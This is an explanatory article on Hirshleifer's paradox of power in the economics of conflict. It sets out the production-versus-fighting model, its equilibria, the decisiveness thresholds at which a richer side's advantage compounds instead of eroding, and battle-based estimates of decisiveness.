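# Hirshleifer's paradox of power: when a stronger side's advantage in conflict erodes and when it compounds

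## Background: dividing resources between producing and fighting

The paradox of power is the finding, in the economics of conflict, that when two unequal sides fight over income, the gap between them often narrows. It is a paradox because the richer side can afford more soldiers, lawyers or lobbyists, and so might be expected to win more and widen the gap. Jack Hirshleifer, the American economist who named the paradox in 1991, explained that a side with few resources can add little to total income by producing but can still capture part of what its rival produces. If rational, it therefore puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting than the richer side does. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) adds that the richer side does pull further ahead once conflict is decisive enough.

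Hirshleifer's examples of the paradox, which Caruso quotes in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, were the Vietnam war and the poor nomadic tribes that for centuries preyed on wealthier cities and empires. Durham and colleagues add the political redistribution of income from rich to poor. These examples illustrate the paradox but do not test it. In Vietnam, for example, the United States had much less at stake than its opponents, and that alone could explain why the poorer side fought harder.

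### Where the model came from

Hirshleifer (1925–2005) worked from 1949 to 1955 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California where much of early game theory was developed, and taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, from 1960. According to The Independent's obituary, *Professor Jack Hirshleifer* (2005), his interest in conflict began at RAND, and he returned to the subject in the early 1980s. By then economists knew him mainly for his work on investment and the value of information.

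Hirshleifer complained that economics had studied only one of two ways to make a living. People can produce things and trade them, which increases total wealth, or they can take what others have produced, which redistributes wealth and uses some of it up in the struggle. His collection *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001), which reprints the 1991 article, quotes the agitator Mary Lease, who told Kansas farmers in the 1890s to "raise less corn and raise more hell". Her proposal was to move effort from production to conflict, and it involved no violence. Hirshleifer used warfare as a metaphor for a much wider range of contests, including strikes, lawsuits, office politics and family quarrels. He wanted a general theory that would explain, among other things, whether conflict makes the rich richer and the poor poorer.

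Others had modelled the choice between producing and taking before Hirshleifer. Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist far better known for his econometrics, did so in a 1954 book. The University of Oslo's *main research areas* gives the book's theme as the economic disparity between regions. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) know of no earlier economist who did this, and they find that this part of Haavelmo's work had no discernible impact. Hirshleifer singled out two later articles. In 1974 Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer described the balance that results when people steal from one another, and in 1982 Goran Skogh and Charles Stuart included defence as well as attack.

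Gordon Tullock began a separate body of work in 1967 on rent-seeking, in which contenders spend money to win a prize whose value is fixed in advance, such as a monopoly licence. The spending is wasteful but does not shrink the prize. In Hirshleifer (1988), *The analytics of continuing conflict*, contenders instead fight over what they have jointly produced, so every unit of effort they move into fighting leaves less to fight over. Hirshleifer (1989), *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared Tullock's formula for turning effort into success, which depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, with one that depends on the difference. The 1991 article, in *Economics and Politics*, kept the jointly produced prize and the ratio formula and used them to study how conflict affects an initial inequality.

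### The model

Two sides each start with a stock of resources and divide it between producing and fighting. They make this choice once, at the same time. Their productive efforts combine into a joint income, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. Neither side can protect any of its output from capture. This is a strong assumption, and a later section relaxes it.

In symbols, following the restatement by Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, the model has four parts. R stands for resources, E for productive effort and F for fighting effort, with a subscript for each side:

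R₁ = E₁ + F₁ and R₂ = E₂ + F₂

I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m, where p₁ + p₂ = 1

I₁ = p₁ × I and I₂ = p₂ × I

The top line is an accounting identity in which each unit of resources goes to either producing or fighting. The line below it gives joint income, I. The factor A is the general level of productivity. It multiplies both sides' incomes equally, so it doesn't affect the ratio between them.

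The exponent s, the complementarity of the two sides, determines how much each side's production gains from the other's. At s = 1 the two outputs add up, so with A = 1, productive efforts of 50 and 50 produce an income of 100. At s = 2 the same efforts produce 200, because each side's work raises the value of the other's. With s still at 2, efforts of 90 and 10 produce 160, and efforts of 100 and 0 produce only 100. Heley gives international trade as an example of what raises s, because the more closely trade links two nations, the more each one's output depends on the other's.

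The third line is the contest success function, the formula that turns fighting efforts into shares. Solved for side 1's share, it becomes

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

The two sides' fighting efforts affect how they divide income only through the ratio between them. Suppose that each side has 100 units of resources, that s and A both equal 1, and that each puts 25 units into fighting. They split an income of 150 equally. If both then raise their fighting effort to 50, the increases cancel out and they still split the income equally, but it falls to 100 because they produce less.

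### Decisiveness

The exponent m is the decisiveness of conflict: how strongly a superior ratio of fighting effort becomes a superior ratio of winnings. Papers in this literature also call it the mass effect parameter, which was Hirshleifer's term in 1989, or effectiveness, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas prefer. For a side with twice its rival's fighting effort, the formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Ratio of winnings | Shares of joint income |
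|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% and 41% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% and 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% and 20% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% and 6% |

At m = 1, winnings are proportional to force, so a side with twice its opponent's force wins two-thirds of the total. At m = 4, the same advantage wins nearly everything. As m grows without limit, the function approaches a step, where the side with even slightly more force wins everything. Hirshleifer pointed out that the Lanchester equations, an early mathematical description of battle, amount to this limiting case, because the larger force in them, adjusted for quality, is certain to win.

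Decisiveness also changes how much a side gains from a little more effort. When m is 1 or less, each added unit of force increases a side's share by less than the unit before it. When m is above 1, each added unit at first increases the share by more than the last, and later by less. Hirshleifer's formula puts this turning point at about 88% of the rival's force when m = 4. A side that is just behind therefore gains a lot from catching up, while a side that is far behind gains almost nothing from a small increase.

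The parameter m can be interpreted as reflecting how much luck affects the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report a derivation by Jia (2005) in which each side's performance equals its force multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for the random factor, the chance of winning takes the form above, and a higher m means less randomness. Where weather, surprise and accident outweigh differences in force, m is low. Decisiveness in this sense is separate from how much damage a conflict does. A long and ruinous war may be indecisive, and in the basic model fighting destroys nothing and only uses up effort that would otherwise have produced income.

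### Shares or chances

Hirshleifer allowed two interpretations of p. It can be the share of the income that a side receives, as when two parties bargain over a budget or hold parts of a territory, or the probability that a side wins all of the income, as in a lawsuit or a war of conquest. For example, if a side has half its rival's force and m = 4, it receives about 6% of the income for certain under the first interpretation, while under the second it has a 1 in 17 chance of receiving all of it and otherwise gets nothing.

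A risk-neutral contender, which cares only about its average income, values these two prospects equally, so the same equations serve for both, with I₁ and I₂ standing for average incomes on the chance reading. After a division into shares, both sides still have something and can contend again, whereas a winner-take-all fight may leave one of them with nothing to contend with. "The poorer side improved its position" then describes an average over many such fights, not the result of any one. The 1991 article is closer to the shares reading. In a passage that Caruso quotes, Hirshleifer sets aside the choice between war and peace and has the parties settle at some steady point between all-out struggle and accommodation.

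### Equilibrium

Each side's best choice depends on what the other side does, so the model predicts an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side could raise its own income by changing its choice alone. Economists call this a Cournot equilibrium or a Nash equilibrium.

If each of the two equal sides above puts 25 of its 100 units into fighting, with m, s and A all equal to 1, each ends with an income of 75. If one side raises its fighting effort to 35 while the other stays at 25, it gets 58% of a total income of 140, or about 82. The pair (25, 25) is therefore not an equilibrium. If each side puts 50 into fighting, each has an income of 50. A side that moves alone to 60 gets about 49.1, and one that moves alone to 40 gets about 48.9, so neither has reason to move.

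Both sides would be better off if each put 25 into fighting instead of 50. An equilibrium in this sense is where two self-interested sides end up when neither can commit itself, or the other, to fighting less. It does not require an agreement and need not be good for anybody.

### Eroding and compounding

Conflict compounds the stronger side's advantage if the ratio of final incomes, I₁/I₂, exceeds the ratio of starting strength, which in the basic model is R₁/R₂, and erodes it if the ratio of incomes is lower. Suppose the richer side starts with 200 units and the poorer with 100, a ratio of 2. Final incomes of 120 and 30 would raise the ratio to 4, compounding the advantage, while incomes of 90 and 60 would lower it to 1.5, eroding the advantage.

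Hirshleifer distinguished two degrees of erosion, which Caruso sets out formally. In the strong form, sides that start with unequal resources end with equal incomes (I₁/I₂ = 1), such as 75 and 75. In the weak form, the poorer side narrows the gap but stays behind, so I₁/I₂ lies between 1 and R₁/R₂, as with incomes of 90 and 60. The strong form holds only when the initial gap is moderate. When m and s both equal 1, it holds as long as the richer side has no more than three times the poorer side's resources, and beyond that only the weak form applies.

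These terms all describe relative position. In that last case the two sides end up level, each with an income of 75. Had neither fought, the poorer side could have produced 100 and the richer side 200 (with s and A equal to 1). Both sides can therefore lose heavily even when the paradox of power holds, and the poorer side improves its relative position because it loses less.

The paradox depends on both the contest success function and how much each side chooses to fight. If both sides always put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, the ratio of their incomes would be (R₁/R₂)^m, so the richer side's advantage would compound if m were above 1, erode if m were below 1, and stay the same if m were exactly 1. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same function with contenders who stake all they have. The winner takes the combined resources, and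 the richer contender can expect to gain when the exponent is above 1 and lose when it is below 1. In Hirshleifer's model, a poor side and a rich side choose to put different fractions of their resources into fighting.

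## Why the poorer side fights harder

The fractions of their resources that the two sides put into fighting depend on what each side gains and loses from one more unit of fighting effort. This is easiest to see when the two outputs add up (s = 1 and A = 1) and the sides are equally good at producing and at fighting. Suppose the richer side has 120 units of resources, the poorer side has 80, and m = 1. If each side starts by putting half of its resources into fighting, 60 units against 40, joint income is 100, of which the richer side receives 60 and the poorer side 40.

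Neither side would stay there. If the poorer side moves one more unit from production to fighting, its share rises by about 0.6 percentage points, which is worth 0.6 units when joint income is 100. The move also lowers joint income by one unit, but the poorer side would have received only 40% of that unit, so it loses 0.4 and gains about 0.2 overall. If the richer side made the same move, its share would rise by about 0.4 percentage points, worth 0.4 units, but it would lose 0.6 units from the fall in joint income. It does better by moving a unit from fighting to production.

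The poorer side has more to gain from fighting, partly because one unit is a proportionally larger addition to a force of 40 than to a force of 60, and so shifts the shares more. The common pool adds to this advantage, because a side that receives only a tenth of the pool loses a tenth of a unit for each unit it stops producing, while its rival loses the rest.

### The first-order conditions

The same comparison of gain and cost gives the equilibrium for any resources and any m. A small increase in F₁ raises side 1's share at the rate

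∂p₁/∂F₁ = m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁

Multiplying this by joint income, I, gives the gain from the last unit of fighting effort. The cost is p₁, because joint income falls by one unit and side 1 would have received the fraction p₁ of it. Side 1 keeps adding fighting effort until gain and cost are equal:

(m × p₁ × p₂ / F₁) × I = p₁

Dividing both sides by p₁ and solving for F₁, and then doing the same for side 2, gives the two first-order conditions:

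F₁ = m × p₂ × I and F₂ = m × p₁ × I

According to these conditions, the side with the smaller share spends more on fighting. According to the contest success function, the side that spends more on fighting has the larger share. Both can hold only if the two sides spend the same amount. In symbols, dividing one condition by the other gives F₁/F₂ = p₂/p₁, and the contest success function makes p₂/p₁ equal to (F₂/F₁)^m. Together they require

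(F₁/F₂)^(1+m) = 1

so F₁ = F₂, whatever the value of m.

The rest is arithmetic. With equal force each side gets half of the joint income, so each spends m × I/2 on fighting and the two together spend m × I. What they do not spend on fighting they produce, so R₁ + R₂ = I + m × I. It follows that

I = (R₁ + R₂) / (1 + m)

F₁ = F₂ = m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

I₁ = I₂ = (R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

These formulas depend only on the sum of the two sides' resources. If each side has enough resources for the fighting effort in the second line, their incomes are equal however that sum was divided at the start, a result known as the strong form of the paradox.

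Hirshleifer explored the model mostly through numerical simulations. The general formulas here agree with those in Martin Wittenberg's *To Prey or Not to Prey?* (2008), which solves a version of the model where the two sides can also differ in productivity and fighting ability.

### Equal incomes from unequal resources

With resources of 120 and 80 and m = 1, each side spends 50 on fighting. The richer side produces 70 and the poorer side 30, so joint income is 100 and each side gets 50.

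The poorer side puts 63% of its resources into fighting and the richer side 42%, but the two forces are the same size. The poorer side therefore fights harder only in proportion to what it has. In the strong form of the paradox, the poorer side never fields the larger force.

Half of all resources go into fighting and produce nothing. If neither side had fought and each had kept its own output, they would have had 120 and 80, so the richer side has lost 70 and the poorer side 30. Wittenberg shows that the fraction of resources lost to fighting is m/(1 + m) as long as both sides still produce something, however unequal they are. Inequality does change how much one side takes from the other. Two sides with 100 units each also spend 50 each on fighting, but each then produces 50 and gets 50 back, so there is no transfer. In the 120/80 case, the richer side produces 70 and keeps 50, a transfer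 of 20 to the poorer side.

The starting gap disappears because neither side's best choice depends on who owned the resources. At m = 1 the first-order condition for side 1 simplifies to

F₁ = √(F₂ × (R₁ + R₂)) − F₂

and the condition for side 2 is the same with F₁ and F₂ exchanged. Any unit of output goes into the same pool, whoever produces it, so a side with 80 units and a side with 120 reply in the same way to a given amount of force. Ownership matters only as a limit on how much each can spend. If the richer side's resources grow from 120 to 140, both sides raise their fighting effort to 55, and both incomes rise from 50 to 55. The richer side has added 20 units and kept 5 of them, and its rival has gained as much without adding anything. To do so, the rival had to put 69% of its resources into fighting, up from 63%.

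The formula also gives a side's best reply when its rival is not at the equilibrium. With 200 units in total, the best reply to a force of 10 is about 35, because a modest force is enough to win most of the pool. The best reply rises to 50 against a force of 50, then falls to about 46 against a force of 80, because so much has gone into fighting that less is left to win. At the equilibrium, each side therefore fights as much as it ever rationally would. Wittenberg proves that this is true at every m, provided that the pool is the sum of the two outputs and both sides still produce something.

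This explains a result that surprised Hirshleifer in 1988. He found that the equilibrium is the same whether both sides choose at once or one side commits first and the other responds. Moving first usually helps a side because its choice can change its rival's response. Here the rival's best reply has levelled off at the equilibrium, so a small change in the first side's force barely changes the reply, and the first side gains nothing by moving first.

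### Why an equilibrium exists at every m

A first-order condition identifies a point where a small change in fighting effort brings no gain, but a larger change still could. This is a concern when m is above 1, because the curve of a side's share then bends upwards before it bends downwards. The side's income might therefore have more than one peak, or a low point where the condition also holds.

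The problem is serious in some contests. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze two identical sides that compete for a prize of fixed value and pay for their effort separately. Each spends m/4 of the prize and wins half of it on average, so its net gain is half the prize multiplied by (1 − m/2). They assume that m is at most 1. If m were above 2, each side would spend more than it won on average and would do better by staying out. But if one side stayed out, the other could win with almost no effort, and the first would then gain by coming back in, so no pair of fixed choices would be stable.

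In Hirshleifer's model a side can lose no more than it puts in, and the logarithm of income gives a short proof that the difficulty does not arise. Income and its logarithm peak at the same point, and since I₁ = p₁ × I,

ln I₁ = ln p₁ + ln I

The slope of this expression, as side 1 raises F₁ and side 2 keeps F₂ fixed, is

m × p₂ / F₁ − 1/I

When F₁ rises, p₂ falls, so the first term shrinks. Joint income also falls, so 1/I grows. The slope therefore decreases throughout, which makes the logarithm concave, with at most one peak. Setting the slope to zero gives F₁ = m × p₂ × I again, so a side that satisfies this first-order condition has made its best available choice. The argument holds for any m, so the equal-force solution is an equilibrium whenever both sides have enough resources to supply that much force.

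Resources of 120 and 80 with m = 4 illustrate this. The formula has each side spend 80 on fighting, which is everything the poorer side has, and joint income is only 40. With the poorer side's force fixed at 80, the richer side's income depends on its own fighting effort as follows:

| Richer side's fighting effort | Its share | Joint income | Its income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6% | 80 | 4.7 |
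| 60 | 24% | 60 | 14.4 |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 20.0 |
| 90 | 62% | 30 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 71% | 20 | 14.2 |

Income rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so it is not concave, but it has a single peak at 80. Wittenberg reaches the same conclusion without logarithms by showing that, as each side shifts resources into production, its income either falls throughout or rises to one maximum and then falls.

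A truce with no fighting is not an equilibrium at any m. If neither side fielded a force, either could take the whole pool by fielding a very small one.

### When the poorer side runs out of resources

The strong form requires the poorer side to match the richer side's force, and its own resources limit how long it can do so. It can afford the equilibrium effort only if

R₂ ≥ m(R₁ + R₂) / (2(1 + m))

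which rearranges to

R₁/R₂ ≤ (2 + m)/m

At m = 1 the limit is 3. With 150 units against 50, the poorer side puts all 50 into fighting, the richer side puts in 50 of its 150, and each ends with 50. Any wider gap and the poorer side can no longer keep up. A higher m lowers the limit, because each side then spends more on fighting and the poorer side exhausts its resources sooner:

| Decisiveness (m) | Resources lost to fighting while both sides produce | Largest starting ratio at which incomes are equal |
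|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.5 to 1 |

Beyond the limit comes full mobilisation. The poorer side puts everything into fighting, so F₂ = R₂, and it produces nothing. Only the richer side still divides its resources. Its first-order condition is still F₁ = m × p₂ × I, but joint income now consists of its own output alone, so I = R₁ − F₁. Let r stand for the starting ratio R₁/R₂, and let x stand for F₁/R₂, the richer side's force as a multiple of the poorer side's. The poorer side's share is then 1/(1 + x^m). Putting these into the condition and dividing by R₂ gives

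x = m(r − x) / (1 + x^m)

or, without the fraction,

x(1 + x^m) = m(r − x)

The ratio of final incomes is the ratio of shares, so I₁/I₂ = x^m.

This equation always has exactly one solution, because the left side rises from zero as x increases while the right side falls to zero. The solution has x above 1 exactly when r is above (2 + m)/m, which is also the condition for the poorer side to want to spend everything it has. Exactly one of the two equilibria therefore applies in any given case.

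At m = 1 the equation becomes x² + 2x = r, which gives x = √(1 + r) − 1. A starting ratio of 8 to 1 gives x = 2, so incomes end at 2 to 1. If the richer side has 160 units and the poorer side has 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and the richer side puts in 40. The richer side uses its other 120 to produce income, of which it keeps 80 and loses 40 to the poorer side. The gap has narrowed but not closed, which is the weak form of the paradox.

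The richer side could field a much larger force, but doing so would lower its income. If it put 100 units into fighting, it would have five times its rival's force and 83% of joint income, but joint income would be only 60, so its own income would fall from 80 to 50. It is now the only producer, so every unit it adds to its force comes directly out of joint income. But the poorer side gains about 1.3 units of income from its last unit of fighting effort and gives up only a third of a unit, so it would add more force if it had any resources left.

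The poorer side in this example ends with 40 units, twice what it started with. It is better off, both in absolute terms and relative to its rival, than if neither side had fought and each had kept its own output. In the 120/80 case, both sides would have been better off without fighting. At m = 1, the poorer side gains in absolute terms only when its rival starts with more than three times its resources, the same ratio at which the strong form stops holding. Less decisive conflict (a lower m) wastes fewer resources, so the poorer side can gain in absolute terms even when both sides end with equal incomes. At m = 0.5, for example, sides that start with 150 and 50 units each spend 33 on fighting and each end with 67.

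This limits Wittenberg's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do best by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Wittenberg treats the conflict model as a version of that game in which each side can choose any degree of cooperation, and suggests that full cooperation could last if the two sides met repeatedly and each threatened to return to fighting. The comparison fits the 120/80 case well, but in the 160/20 case the threat would not deter the poorer side, which gets twice as much from fighting as it would from peace if each side kept its own output. To keep the peace, the richer side would have to give it roughly 20 units each time.

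Differences in the starting ratio affect the two sides as follows when m = 1:

| Starting ratio of resources | Poorer side's resources put into fighting | Richer side's resources put into fighting | Ratio of final incomes | All resources lost to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 63% | 42% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 to 1 | 100% | 33% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 to 1 | 100% | 25% | 2 to 1 | 33% |
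| 24 to 1 | 100% | 17% | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 99 to 1 | 100% | 9% | 9 to 1 | 10% |

Up to 3 to 1, the losses stay at half of all resources. After that they decline, because the poorer side has too little to threaten much of the richer side's output and the richer side needs less force to hold it off. Wittenberg concludes that, where taking is effective, very unequal societies may waste less on conflict than moderately unequal ones. As an illustration, Wittenberg says that crime in South Africa became a notable problem for richer citizens only once poorer people could get weapons, hire lawyers or bribe the police. This matches the pattern in the table, but it is only one country and there are other possible explanations. The fraction of its own output that the richer side loses to its rival also peaks at 3 to 1, where it is half, and falls to a tenth at 99 to 1.

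The switch from matching to full mobilisation does not depend on joint production. It also appears in a simpler model in Florida State University's lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, where m = 1 and two nations fight over an outside prize of fixed value. If both nations have at least a quarter of the prize to spend, each does best by spending exactly that much, and they gain equally from the war however much richer one of them is. If the poorer nation has less than that, it spends everything and gains less than its rival. For example, when the prize is 90 and the poorer nation has only 10 units, it spends all 10 and the richer nation spends 20. After subtracting what they spent, the poorer nation gains 20 and the richer one gains 40.

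According to the lecture notes, the equal result is less surprising than it looks because the assumptions nearly guarantee it. Neither nation's wealth enters its calculation until that nation runs short. The same is true of the strong form in Hirshleifer's model. Each nation in the lecture notes keeps whatever it does not spend, so the two end with equal gains and unequal wealth, but Hirshleifer's sides end with equal incomes because they have nothing outside the common pool.

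Chowdhury (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, models an attacker and a defender who each divide fixed resources between production and conflict, and again finds that one side may stop producing altogether. Both sides produce in one equilibrium and the attacker puts everything into conflict in the other, but the two cannot occur under the same conditions. Chowdhury suggests that the results may help explain Russia's militarised economy and Ukraine's sustained spending on defence. No actual country has stopped producing, so full mobilisation at best approximates a war economy.

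At m = 1, conflict erodes the richer side's advantage however large the starting gap. When the poorer side mobilises fully, the ratio of final incomes equals x, the ratio of the two forces. This is always below r, the starting ratio of resources, because the richer side keeps part of its resources for production. In the 8-to-1 case, it fields only twice its rival's force. When m is above 1, the ratio of incomes is x^m, which is larger than x, so the richer side may end up further ahead than it began.

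## How decisive conflict must be before the richer side gains

In the basic model, decisiveness has to be well above 1 before the richer side pulls further ahead. Suppose again that the richer side has 160 units of resources and the poorer side 20, with s and A equal to 1 and the two sides equally skilled, and let m rise from 1 to 4. A gap of 8 to 1 is past the point of full mobilisation at all four values. The poorer side therefore always puts its 20 units into fighting, and only the richer side's choice varies. The equation for full mobilisation becomes x(1 + x^m) = m(8 − x), where x is the richer side's force as a multiple of the poorer side's. Its solutions give these outcomes:

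| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's force | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 96.2 | 21.3 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 106.7 | 13.3 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 113.3 | 9.3 | 12.1 to 1 |

These figures, and the thresholds below, come from solving the model's equations here, not from Hirshleifer's article.

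In all four cases, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting and the richer side only about a quarter. Yet the poorer side's relative position improves at m = 1 and m = 2, stays the same at m = 3 and worsens at m = 4. The gap between a poor contender and a rich one therefore won't necessarily narrow just because the poor one fights harder.

The richer side's force stays close to twice its rival's as m rises. A higher m makes an extra unit of force more effective, but it also leaves the poorer side with less to take, and the two effects nearly cancel. A twofold advantage in force does bring in more at a higher m. To keep its lead of 8 to 1, the richer side would have to put 100% of its resources into fighting at m = 1, 35% at m = 2, 25% at m = 3 and 21% at m = 4. It chooses 25%, 27%, 25% and 23%, which is more than it needs only at m = 4.

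At m = 4, the richer side gains only relative to its rival. It ends with 113 units instead of the 160 it could have produced in peace, a loss of 29%, while its rival loses 53%.

### The threshold at m = 3

For a general starting ratio r, the richer side gains under full mobilisation when the ratio of incomes, x^m, exceeds r, or in other words when x exceeds r^(1/m). In the equation x(1 + x^m) = m(r − x), the left side rises with x and the right side falls. The solution therefore lies above r^(1/m) exactly when the left side is still the smaller of the two at that point:

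r^(1/m) × (1 + r) < m(r − r^(1/m))

Dividing by r^(1/m) and rearranging gives the condition for the richer side to gain:

m × r^(1 − 1/m) > 1 + r + m

With r = 8 and m = 3, both sides of the condition equal 12, so the gap in the example neither widens nor narrows. At m = 4, the left side is about 19 and the right side is 13.

It remains to ask whether some other starting gap would let the richer side gain at a lower m. Let q stand for r^(1/m), so that r = q^m. The condition becomes

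q^(m − 1) × (m − q) > m + 1

For m above 1, the left side is largest when q = m − 1, where it equals (m − 1)^(m − 1). So there is a gap that lets the richer side gain only if

(m − 1)^(m − 1) > m + 1

This compares 1 with 3 at m = 2, 4 with 4 at m = 3, and 27 with 5 at m = 4. The left side is always smaller when m is between 1 and 3. At m = 1 or below, the ratio of incomes can't exceed the ratio of forces, which is less than r. So the richer side can't gain at m = 3 or below, whatever the starting gap. The best gap for the richer side at m = 3 has q = 2, so r = 8. At that m, conflict leaves a lead of 8 to 1 unchanged and erodes every other lead.

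In his summary of the 1991 article, which Durham and colleagues reuse for their chapter, Hirshleifer writes only that decisiveness must be "sufficiently high" for the richer side to gain. With additive production and equal abilities, it must be above 3. Between 1 and 3, extra force can bring increasing returns, but the richer side's lead in resources does not grow. The threshold is lower when the two sides fight over the resource base itself and not only over income.

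### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

Even above m = 3, the richer side gains only if its initial lead falls within a certain band. At m = 4 the band runs from about 2.2 to 1 up to about 235 to 1:

| Starting ratio of resources (m = 4) | Richer side's resources put into fighting | Ratio of forces | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 67% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 58% | 1.17 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
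| 3 to 1 | 46% | 1.38 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 8 to 1 | 23% | 1.87 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 81 to 1 | 4% | 3.15 to 1 | 98 to 1 |
| 235 to 1 | 2% | 3.92 to 1 | 235 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.5% | 5.25 to 1 | 757 to 1 |

Below the band, the poorer side can still match its rival's force or come close. With twice the resources, the richer side fields only 17% more force. At m = 4, this gives it an 85% advantage in income, which is still less than its initial 100% advantage in resources. A larger force would improve its relative position, but the richer side is maximising its own income and already spends more than half of its resources on fighting.

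Above the band, the richer side already has almost everything. With a starting lead of 1,000 to 1, it receives 99.87% of joint income, or 757 times as much as its rival. Doubling its force would use about half of one per cent of output but raise its share by only about an eighth of a percentage point, so it has no reason to do so. For very large gaps, the ratio of incomes is close to (m × r)^(m/(m + 1)). At m = 4, a tenfold increase in the starting gap therefore raises the final gap only about 6.3 times. A large enough lead erodes at any finite m, though the poorer side can still end up far behind.

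The band widens quickly as m rises:

| Decisiveness (m) | Starting gaps that conflict widens |
|---|---|
| 3 | None |
| 3.5 | 2.8 to 1 up to 63 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.2 to 1 up to 235 to 1 |
| 5 | 1.7 to 1 up to about 3,100 to 1 |

Only in the limit of infinite m, the case that Lanchester's equations describe, does the band take in every gap.

### Estimates from battles

Whether real conflicts pass the threshold is an empirical question. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer 2000) calls decisiveness a crucial determinant of a conflict's outcome. Most of the evidence on decisiveness comes from battles, because historians have recorded how many soldiers fought and who won.

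Hirshleifer thought battles were highly decisive. In 1989 he wrote that a side makes an "enormous gain" when its forces go from just below the enemy's to just above. He cited Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel who built a large collection of battle data. Dupuy's curves relating strength to success in fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War were generally steepest near the point of equal force. The steepest part was slightly off that point, which Dupuy attributed to German units being more effective.

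This evidence describes the shape of the curve but does not give a value of m. In the ratio formula, the curve is steepest at 58% of the rival's force when m = 2 and at 79% when m = 3, and this point approaches equality only as m grows without limit. Dupuy's curves are steepest near equal force, so they fit a high m better than a low one. Hirshleifer, however, took that steepness as a reason to consider the difference formula instead.

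Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m directly. The first sample was 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars, with force measured by the number of soldiers on each side. Recording a battle from both sides would count it twice, so in the main analysis Hwang chose one side of each battle at random, with equal odds, then fitted the success formula with adjustments for particular armies and wars. The second sample was 188 observations from the Second World War, with force measured by Dupuy's ratios of "combat power".

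| Sample | Estimated m | Standard error | Outcomes correctly predicted | Chance of winning with twice the force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century battles | 0.70 | 0.12 | 68% | 62% |
| Second World War | 3.42 | 0.68 | 84% | 91% |

The formula gives the last column for sides that are otherwise equal. Hwang concluded that the large advantage of being slightly stronger, which Hirshleifer had treated as a general fact about warfare, appears only in the Second World War data.

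If m were 0.70 for a conflict as a whole, the paradox would hold for every starting gap, and incomes would end up equal for gaps of up to nearly 4 to 1. If m were 3.42, the richer side would gain a little when its lead was between about 3 to 1 and 50 to 1. A lead of 8 to 1 would become 9.7 to 1. But the estimate of 3.42 has a standard error of 0.68, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1 to 4.7, so m could be below the threshold of 3 even for these battles.

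The two estimates also use different measures of force, which probably exaggerates the contrast between them. A headcount leaves out artillery, training, terrain and leadership. With so much error in the measure, large recorded advantages often fail to bring victory, and the estimate of m is usually too low. Combat power has the opposite problem. Dupuy's formulas calculate it from weapons, troops and the circumstances of the battle. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's research, lists surprise, the relative effectiveness of the troops, terrain and defensive posture among those circumstances, and states that once they are all quantified, the side with more combat power "is always seen to prevail". Analysts developed this measure by studying who won, so it will predict winners well and the estimate of m will be correspondingly high. Some of the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 may reflect a real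 change in warfare, but the two samples can't show how much.

A third set of results suggests that decisiveness is low, at least for numbers of soldiers. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analyzed battles from 1600 to 1973 and estimated how several factors changed the attacker's chance of success. The average attacker had 2.2 times the defender's strength. Around that level, an increase of 1 in the force ratio (from 2.2 to 3.2, say) added about 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, while better leadership added 45, better morale 27 and surprise 14 (figures reproduced in Jia and Skaperdas's *Technologies of Conflict*, 2011). Rotte and Schmidt did not estimate m, but if the sides are otherwise equal, a gain of 5 points at that ratio corresponds to an m of about 0.5. They still concluded, against writers who stressed technology, that superior numbers had kept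 their importance throughout the period, which is possible even if m is far below 3.

### From battles to wars

The m in Hirshleifer's model describes how a whole conflict divides income, not just a single battle. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* ranks six levels of fighting, from the top down: war, campaign, battle, engagement, action and duel. Hwang notes that a battle normally lasts a day or two, while a war usually lasts months or years.

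A war can be indecisive even when its battles are decisive, because the weaker side has some choice about where to fight. Suppose the stronger side has 100 units of force and must guard ten provinces equally, with 10 units in each. If the weaker side spreads its 50 units equally too, it is outnumbered 2 to 1 everywhere, and at m = 4 it can expect to win only 6% of the provinces. If it instead puts 10 units into each of five provinces and abandons the rest, it can expect to win half of those five, or 25% of the total. This reduces the stronger side's expected advantage in provinces won from 16 to 1 to 3 to 1. The war as a whole then has an effective m of about 1.6, although m is still 4 in each battle.

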